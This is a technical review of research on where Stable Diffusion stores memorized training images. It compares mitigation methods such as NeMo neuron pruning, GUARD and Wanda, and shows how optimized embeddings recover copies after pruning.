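On 72 strongly memorized verbatim captions for Stable Diffusion v1.4, GUARD reduced the SSCD score from 0.875 to 0.079, compared with 0.115 for embedding adjustment and 0.113 for attention rescaling. Template captions were harder on v1.4, where GUARD reduced the score only from 0.776 to 0.517. On v2.0, it reduced the score from 0.735 to 0.193. These template scores aren't comparable with those from the NeMo experiments, because Zhao and colleagues kept only captions whose images scored above 0.7.

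GUARD's low scores came with a drop in CLIP alignment on the verbatim captions, from 0.346 to 0.266. That is below the 0.299 that the team measured on a sample of the model's training captions. The team chose the settings with the lowest SSCD score among those that kept alignment above a set minimum, so gentler settings may match the captions better.

Zhao and colleagues compared GUARD with random tokens, embedding adjustment, attention rescaling and a method that adjusts the starting noise, but not with NeMo. Attention rescaling scored slightly better than NeMo in 2024 and slightly worse than GUARD in 2026. This is only weak evidence that GUARD suppresses verbatim copies at least as well as NeMo, because the two comparisons used different captions and settings.

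Two other recent papers also leave NeMo out of their comparisons. In *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, which cites NeMo, Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) spread attention more evenly across the caption in the early steps and then strengthen the effect of its words. This gave an SSCD score of 0.2265 across the 500 captions. Adjusting the starting noise gave the same score but worse CLIP alignment, 0.265 against 0.273.

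*Broken Memories* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that monitors how far the latent moves at each step. Memorized captions cause unusually large or erratic movements, which the method corrects before the image is finished. Huang and colleagues report a memorization rate of 0.0% on Stable Diffusion v1.4, with about 0.01 seconds added per image. Their overview of representative baselines does not include NeMo.

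Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that someone with access to the weights can still retrieve the images, as with any method that acts during generation. The removal test gives no new information about such methods, because they leave the weights unchanged and the unedited model is already known to copy when given the original captions.

The table's last column gives the memorization rate with optimized embeddings for verbatim images on Stable Diffusion v1.4.

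| Method | What it changes | Main cost | Can someone with the weights undo it? | Removal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | The caption | Poorer match to the caption if there are many tokens | Yes, by leaving them out | Not applicable |
| Embedding adjustment | The caption's embedding | Gradients for every caption and seed | Yes, by leaving it out | Not applicable |
| Attention rescaling | Attention during generation | Extra code at every generation | Yes, by leaving it out | Not applicable |
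| GUARD | Guidance and attention | A third noise prediction at every step | Yes, by leaving it out | Not applicable |
| NeMo | A few value neurons per image | About 16 seconds per verbatim caption, once | Optimized embeddings get around it | Failed (0.99) |
| Wanda pruning | About 1% of the weights in certain feed-forward layers | FID rises to 16.86 | Optimized embeddings get around it | Failed (about 0.72) |
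| ESD | Weights, through fine-tuning | About 1 hour | Optimized embeddings get around it | Failed (0.98) |
| Concept Ablation | Weights, through fine-tuning | About 18 hours | Optimized embeddings get around it | Failed (0.97) |
| SISS | All U-Net weights | A separate training run per image | For some images | Failed in part (0.39) |
| Fine-tuning on optimized embeddings | All U-Net weights | About 2.5 hours for 112 images | For some images, with a longer search | Passed (0.02) |

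## What the results show about where memorized images are stored

Deactivating a few neurons stops most copying from the original captions, yet the edited model can still produce the images. Both results bear on whether memorization is "local", but that word can mean at least three things:

- A few neurons carry the signal that makes one caption produce its training image.
- The same neurons matter for every input that produces that image.
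- The image itself is stored in those neurons.

NeMo's results support the first of these for most verbatim captions. They don't establish either of the others, and later experiments count against both.

### How many neurons one caption depends on

Hintersdorf and colleagues needed to deactivate only one neuron for 28 of the 112 verbatim captions. Five or fewer were enough for two-thirds of the verbatim captions. Template captions varied far more. About 30% needed five or fewer neurons, but about a third involved 50 or more.

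Hintersdorf's team suspects that template memorization is spread over more neurons because the images vary more. The measurement may also contribute, because the SSIM memorization score compares whole noise predictions and, as the team acknowledges, can't always separate the copied part of an image from the rest.

Some neurons are linked to many captions. Neurons 25 and 221 in the first value layer together account for 17% (about 19) of the verbatim captions. The team associates neuron 25 with pictures of people and neuron 221 with podcast covers. In the third value layer, neurons 507 and 517 affect several template captions for iPhone cases.

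Hintersdorf's team deactivated the most frequently selected neurons while running 500 ordinary captions, and compared the output of each cross-attention layer with the original. Even with 100 neurons off, the cosine similarity was at least 0.98. The team concludes that other neurons can take over their function. A simpler explanation is that each neuron contributes little to an ordinary caption in the first place.

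The small counts show how few neurons need to be deactivated to interrupt the copying, not how much of the network takes part in it. If ten neurons had to work together to trigger a copy, deactivating any one of them might stop it, and NeMo's refinement stage could return a single neuron. A stronger test would transfer the activations of the neurons NeMo finds to a run with an ordinary caption and check whether the memorized image appears. Neither the NeMo paper nor Kowalczuk's team reports such a test.

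"Enough" is also a loose standard here. NeMo measures success at the first denoising step, and about a fifth of the verbatim images still appeared at least once in ten full generations. With those qualifications, the claim about captions holds up well for verbatim memorization but holds for only a minority of template captions.

### Many inputs for one image

Kowalczuk and colleagues ran 100 searches for embeddings that would produce one memorized image, optimizing each embedding from a different random starting point. All 100 searches succeeded within 50 steps. The resulting embeddings were scattered, even further apart than their starting points. Searches that started from the embeddings of 100 ordinary captions gave the same result.

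Inputs that produce this image therefore do not all lie near its caption's embedding. But this is weak evidence about where the weights store the image. Almost every embedding stayed close to where its search began, so the results are scattered largely because the starting points were. Very different inputs could also act through the same few neurons.

The team therefore measured how much each layer's activations differed between the 100 embeddings at the first denoising step, with the starting noise fixed. They did the same for captions of 100 different memorized images. If one image had one characteristic activation pattern, its 100 embeddings should have produced more similar activations than the 100 unrelated captions did. In the value layers that NeMo searches, activations varied about equally in the two groups. In the feed-forward layers that Wanda prunes, activations were only slightly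 more alike for the one image's embeddings.

For the value layers, this nearly follows from how scattered the embeddings are. A value layer only multiplies the embedding by a fixed matrix, so very different embeddings will usually give very different activations. The measure also adds up differences across a whole layer, so the total would hardly change if a few neurons responded identically to all 100 embeddings.

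Layers that process the picture are more informative, but the results there are mixed. Activations still varied a lot between embeddings for the same image. But in layers such as the query layers of self-attention, where parts of the picture interact, activations varied significantly more between captions for different images, and the gap widened in deeper layers. Kowalczuk's team regards this as expected, since different images need different activations. The result also suggests that the 100 inputs become more alike inside the network as the picture takes shape, which fits poorly with the team's summary that locality is absent from every layer.

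### Whether NeMo selects the same neurons

Kowalczuk and colleagues next ran NeMo and Wanda separately on each embedding and compared the weights that each method selected. They divided the number of weights in both selections by the number in at least one of them:

agreement = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Wanda's agreement was below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo's was above 0.8 in every layer except the first, where it was about 0.6.

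NeMo's high agreement values are misleading because the team sets agreement to 1 when both selections are empty in a layer, and NeMo selected no neurons for verbatim captions in layers 2, 6 and 7. The value of 0.6 in layer 1 is more useful because most of the neurons NeMo selected are there.

Two sets of four neurons with three in common have an agreement of 0.6, so that score isn't low in itself. But captions for *different* images agreed about as much, so the neurons NeMo selects aren't specific to one image. This is a problem for the idea that a memorized image has a fixed location.

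Some of the disagreement may come from NeMo rather than the model. Deactivating any one of several sets of neurons can often prevent the same copy, and refinement keeps only one set. NeMo also detects unusual activations by comparing them with those for ordinary captions, and an embedding that began as random noise may cause unusual activations in many neurons at once. The 100 embeddings all belong to one image, so they can't show how much the overlap varies between images.

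Running NeMo repeatedly is a better test, and the team did this for the whole verbatim set. After each round of pruning, they searched for new embeddings that still produced the images, ran NeMo on those, and deactivated the additional neurons it found. The table gives the memorization rate after each round.

| Round | After pruning | With newly optimized embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
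| 2 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

Each new search found an input that produced the memorized image despite the neurons already deactivated. If the same neurons mattered for every input, the first round would have been enough. In some cases NeMo eventually detected no memorization, so it had no more neurons to deactivate. These results are strong evidence against the claim that a fixed set of value neurons controls whether the model produces an image, whatever the input.

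### What unnatural inputs can and cannot refute

NeMo's original result was about captions, and users can't type an optimized embedding as a prompt. Kowalczuk and colleagues themselves found that these embeddings have no meaningful relation to real text, and their search for working text prompts failed. The scattered embeddings show that the model has other ways to produce the same image, most of which ordinary users may never use. This is consistent with the finding that a particular caption acts through a few neurons.

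However, some of the embeddings that still produce memorized images are close to the original caption's embedding. After NeMo deactivated the memorization neurons, one optimization step from the caption's embedding brought back 73% of the verbatim-memorized images. With the paper's settings, one step changes each number in the embedding by at most about 0.1, and so moves the whole embedding by at most a tenth of its typical length. One step from a random starting point brought back none of the images, but ten steps brought back 79% from either start.

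Paraphrases would be a fairer test of ordinary language. Different wordings can apparently lead to the same image in the unedited model. When Kowalczuk's team prepared captions for Concept Ablation, they couldn't find any paraphrase that avoided the copy for seven highly memorized captions. One could deactivate the neurons NeMo finds for one wording and then test the other wordings. The team tested paraphrases after Wanda pruning and after fine-tuning, but not after NeMo.

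### The case for a few attention heads

Lian and colleagues argue that memorization is concentrated after all, in a few attention heads in the early cross-attention layers. They score each head by comparing its attention map with the caption, A^c, and without it, A^u:

S = 1 − cos(A^c, A^u)

A high score means the caption strongly changes where the head attends. For memorized captions, a few heads in the first four layers scored far above the others, while the scores for ordinary captions were much more even. Mostly the same heads stood out at nearly every denoising step.

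Lian's team tested whether these heads cause the copying by weakening three heads in each of the first four layers, reducing their output in stages to zero. Weakening the three highest-scoring heads reduced the SSCD score substantially, while weakening the three lowest-scoring heads did almost nothing. Weakening three random heads had a moderate effect, which is unsurprising because three heads drawn at random from eight include at least one of the top three about 82% of the time.

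Their finished method, which removes only the caption-specific part of each head's output, reduced the SSCD score on Stable Diffusion v1.4 from 0.79 to 0.20 for verbatim captions and from 0.43 to 0.15 for template captions. CLIP alignment fell from 0.30 to 0.26 across all 500 captions but barely changed for ordinary captions.

The method also reduced copying on Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, but the evidence is limited. Only 32 of the captions produced images with an SSCD score above 0.30 on this model. The method lowered the average score from 0.337 to 0.222, while adding random tokens lowered it to 0.225.

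These results support NeMo's account of how captions work. The selected heads overlap with NeMo's neurons well above chance, which also supports the account.

The later layers also contribute to copying. Suppressing the selected heads in all twelve of them reduced the SSCD score from 0.51 to 0.22, close to the 0.16 achieved with the first four layers. But it damaged CLIP alignment much more, lowering it to 0.19. The caption thus influences copying throughout the network, but weakening that influence in the early layers does the least damage.

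Lian and colleagues tested only captions, not optimized embeddings, and they don't discuss the evidence from Kowalczuk's team. Their results don't show whether other inputs use the same heads. Applying their score to the 100 embeddings for one image would test this directly. For now, the two papers are compatible, because captions may rely on a few early heads even if other inputs can bypass them.

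### Why stopping a copy does not locate the image

A neuron can be necessary for producing an image without storing it. If the caption's signal has to pass through a neuron, deactivating that neuron prevents the model from copying the image, even when all the information about the image is stored later in the network. Hintersdorf and colleagues accept that their neurons only trigger the copying and that other parts of the network carry it out. Elsewhere, they describe single neurons as "responsible for memorizing" training images, which is easy to read as a claim that the neurons store them.

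A single neuron is unlikely to store an image because it is too small. A value neuron in Stable Diffusion v1.4 has 768 weights, one for each number in a token's embedding. For a given caption it outputs 77 numbers, one per token, which stay the same throughout generation. The latent of an image has 16,384 numbers. A neuron's output could help to select a picture, but other weights would have to supply most of the detail. Neuron 221 also affects several different podcast covers, which is easier to explain if it is a shared trigger than if it stores one image.

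The removal test gives more direct evidence. With NeMo's neurons deactivated, the remaining weights could still produce almost every verbatim image after a short search for an embedding. An embedding can itself carry information about a picture, but searches for ordinary images took far longer, so most of the information about the memorized ones must still have been in the model. The deactivated neurons might have held some of it too, but they weren't necessary for reproducing most of these images.

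The importance of early layers has a similar explanation. Lian and colleagues suggest that these layers set the subject and layout, and that a change there can grow more because it passes through more of the network. An early layer can therefore have a large effect on the output simply because it comes early.

Kowalczuk and colleagues also conclude that memorization is distributed across the whole model. Their evidence for this is less conclusive than their evidence that memorized images aren't stored in the neurons NeMo finds. They compared selected weights only in the layers that NeMo and Wanda edit, and they accept that memorization might still be localized to some extent in self-attention or convolutional layers. They also cite work by Zhang and colleagues suggesting that memorized images produce characteristic "spiky" activations. On that view, an input only has to steer the model towards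 the right internal state. Many different inputs could lead to the same state, even if the weights that produce it are concentrated in one part of the model.

Chavhan and colleagues found that Wanda selected largely the same feed-forward weights, under 1% of those examined, for their ten sets of memorized captions. They took this as evidence of a shared subspace for memorization. But their method compares memorized captions with an empty one, so some of the overlap may come from weights that any caption would use. If so, it may be impossible to separate the weights for memorization cleanly from the rest.

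Removing 10% of these weights made nearly all the images unrecoverable within the limits of the test, but it also damaged related content. Kowalczuk's team generated pictures from paraphrases of the memorized captions before and after pruning. CLIP alignment fell from 0.37 to 0.33 for the verbatim group, and the FID between the two sets of pictures was 80.7. Some change is unavoidable when a model stops copying, and the team's own fine-tuned model had an FID of 49.2 on a similar test. The larger change after pruning with Wanda suggests that weights needed for the memorized images also help to produce ordinary people and objects.

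The team's results with LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning, are harder to interpret. LoRA adds small trainable matrices to a model's layers instead of changing all its weights freely. Even after 50 passes through the images, with adapters on all the fully connected and convolutional layers, optimized embeddings still recovered some of the images. Kowalczuk and colleagues see this as further evidence that memorization is distributed. But LoRA restricts how each layer can change as well as the number of trainable weights, so its failure to remove all the images doesn't show where they are stored.

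### Comparison with classifiers and language models

Pratyush Maini and colleagues, in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), studied the same problem in image classifiers that had memorized the labels of unusual training examples. They deactivated units one after another until the classifier changed its answer for a memorized example. According to Chavhan and colleagues, a few neurons or channels scattered over different layers were responsible for the memorization, and removing them left general performance intact.

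This resembles NeMo's result, but a classifier has to remember much less. It receives the image as input and only has to assign it one of a fixed set of labels, whereas a diffusion model has to produce the image. A few units could plausibly store an exceptional label, but the same number of value neurons could do little more than trigger the recall of an image.

Language models are a closer parallel, because they also have to reproduce the content. Niklas Stoehr and colleagues, in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024), found that memorization of whole paragraphs involved many layers and components but still had a recognizable pattern. Memorized paragraphs produced larger gradients in the lower layers, and one low-layer attention head, which attended mainly to rare words, seemed especially involved. Like the early heads that Lian's team found, it may help the model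 recognize a distinctive prompt without storing the text that follows.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested whether locating a fact in a language model helps in editing it. The paper used causal tracing, a common technique that corrupts the model's input and then restores individual activations to see which ones bring back the fact. The tracing results were essentially no help in choosing which layer to edit, and edits to layers that tracing had not identified could work just as well. NeMo avoids part of this difficulty because it chooses neurons by trying the edit itself. That makes it a reasonable way to find where to block a caption, but a successful edit is still not evidence that the image was stored there.
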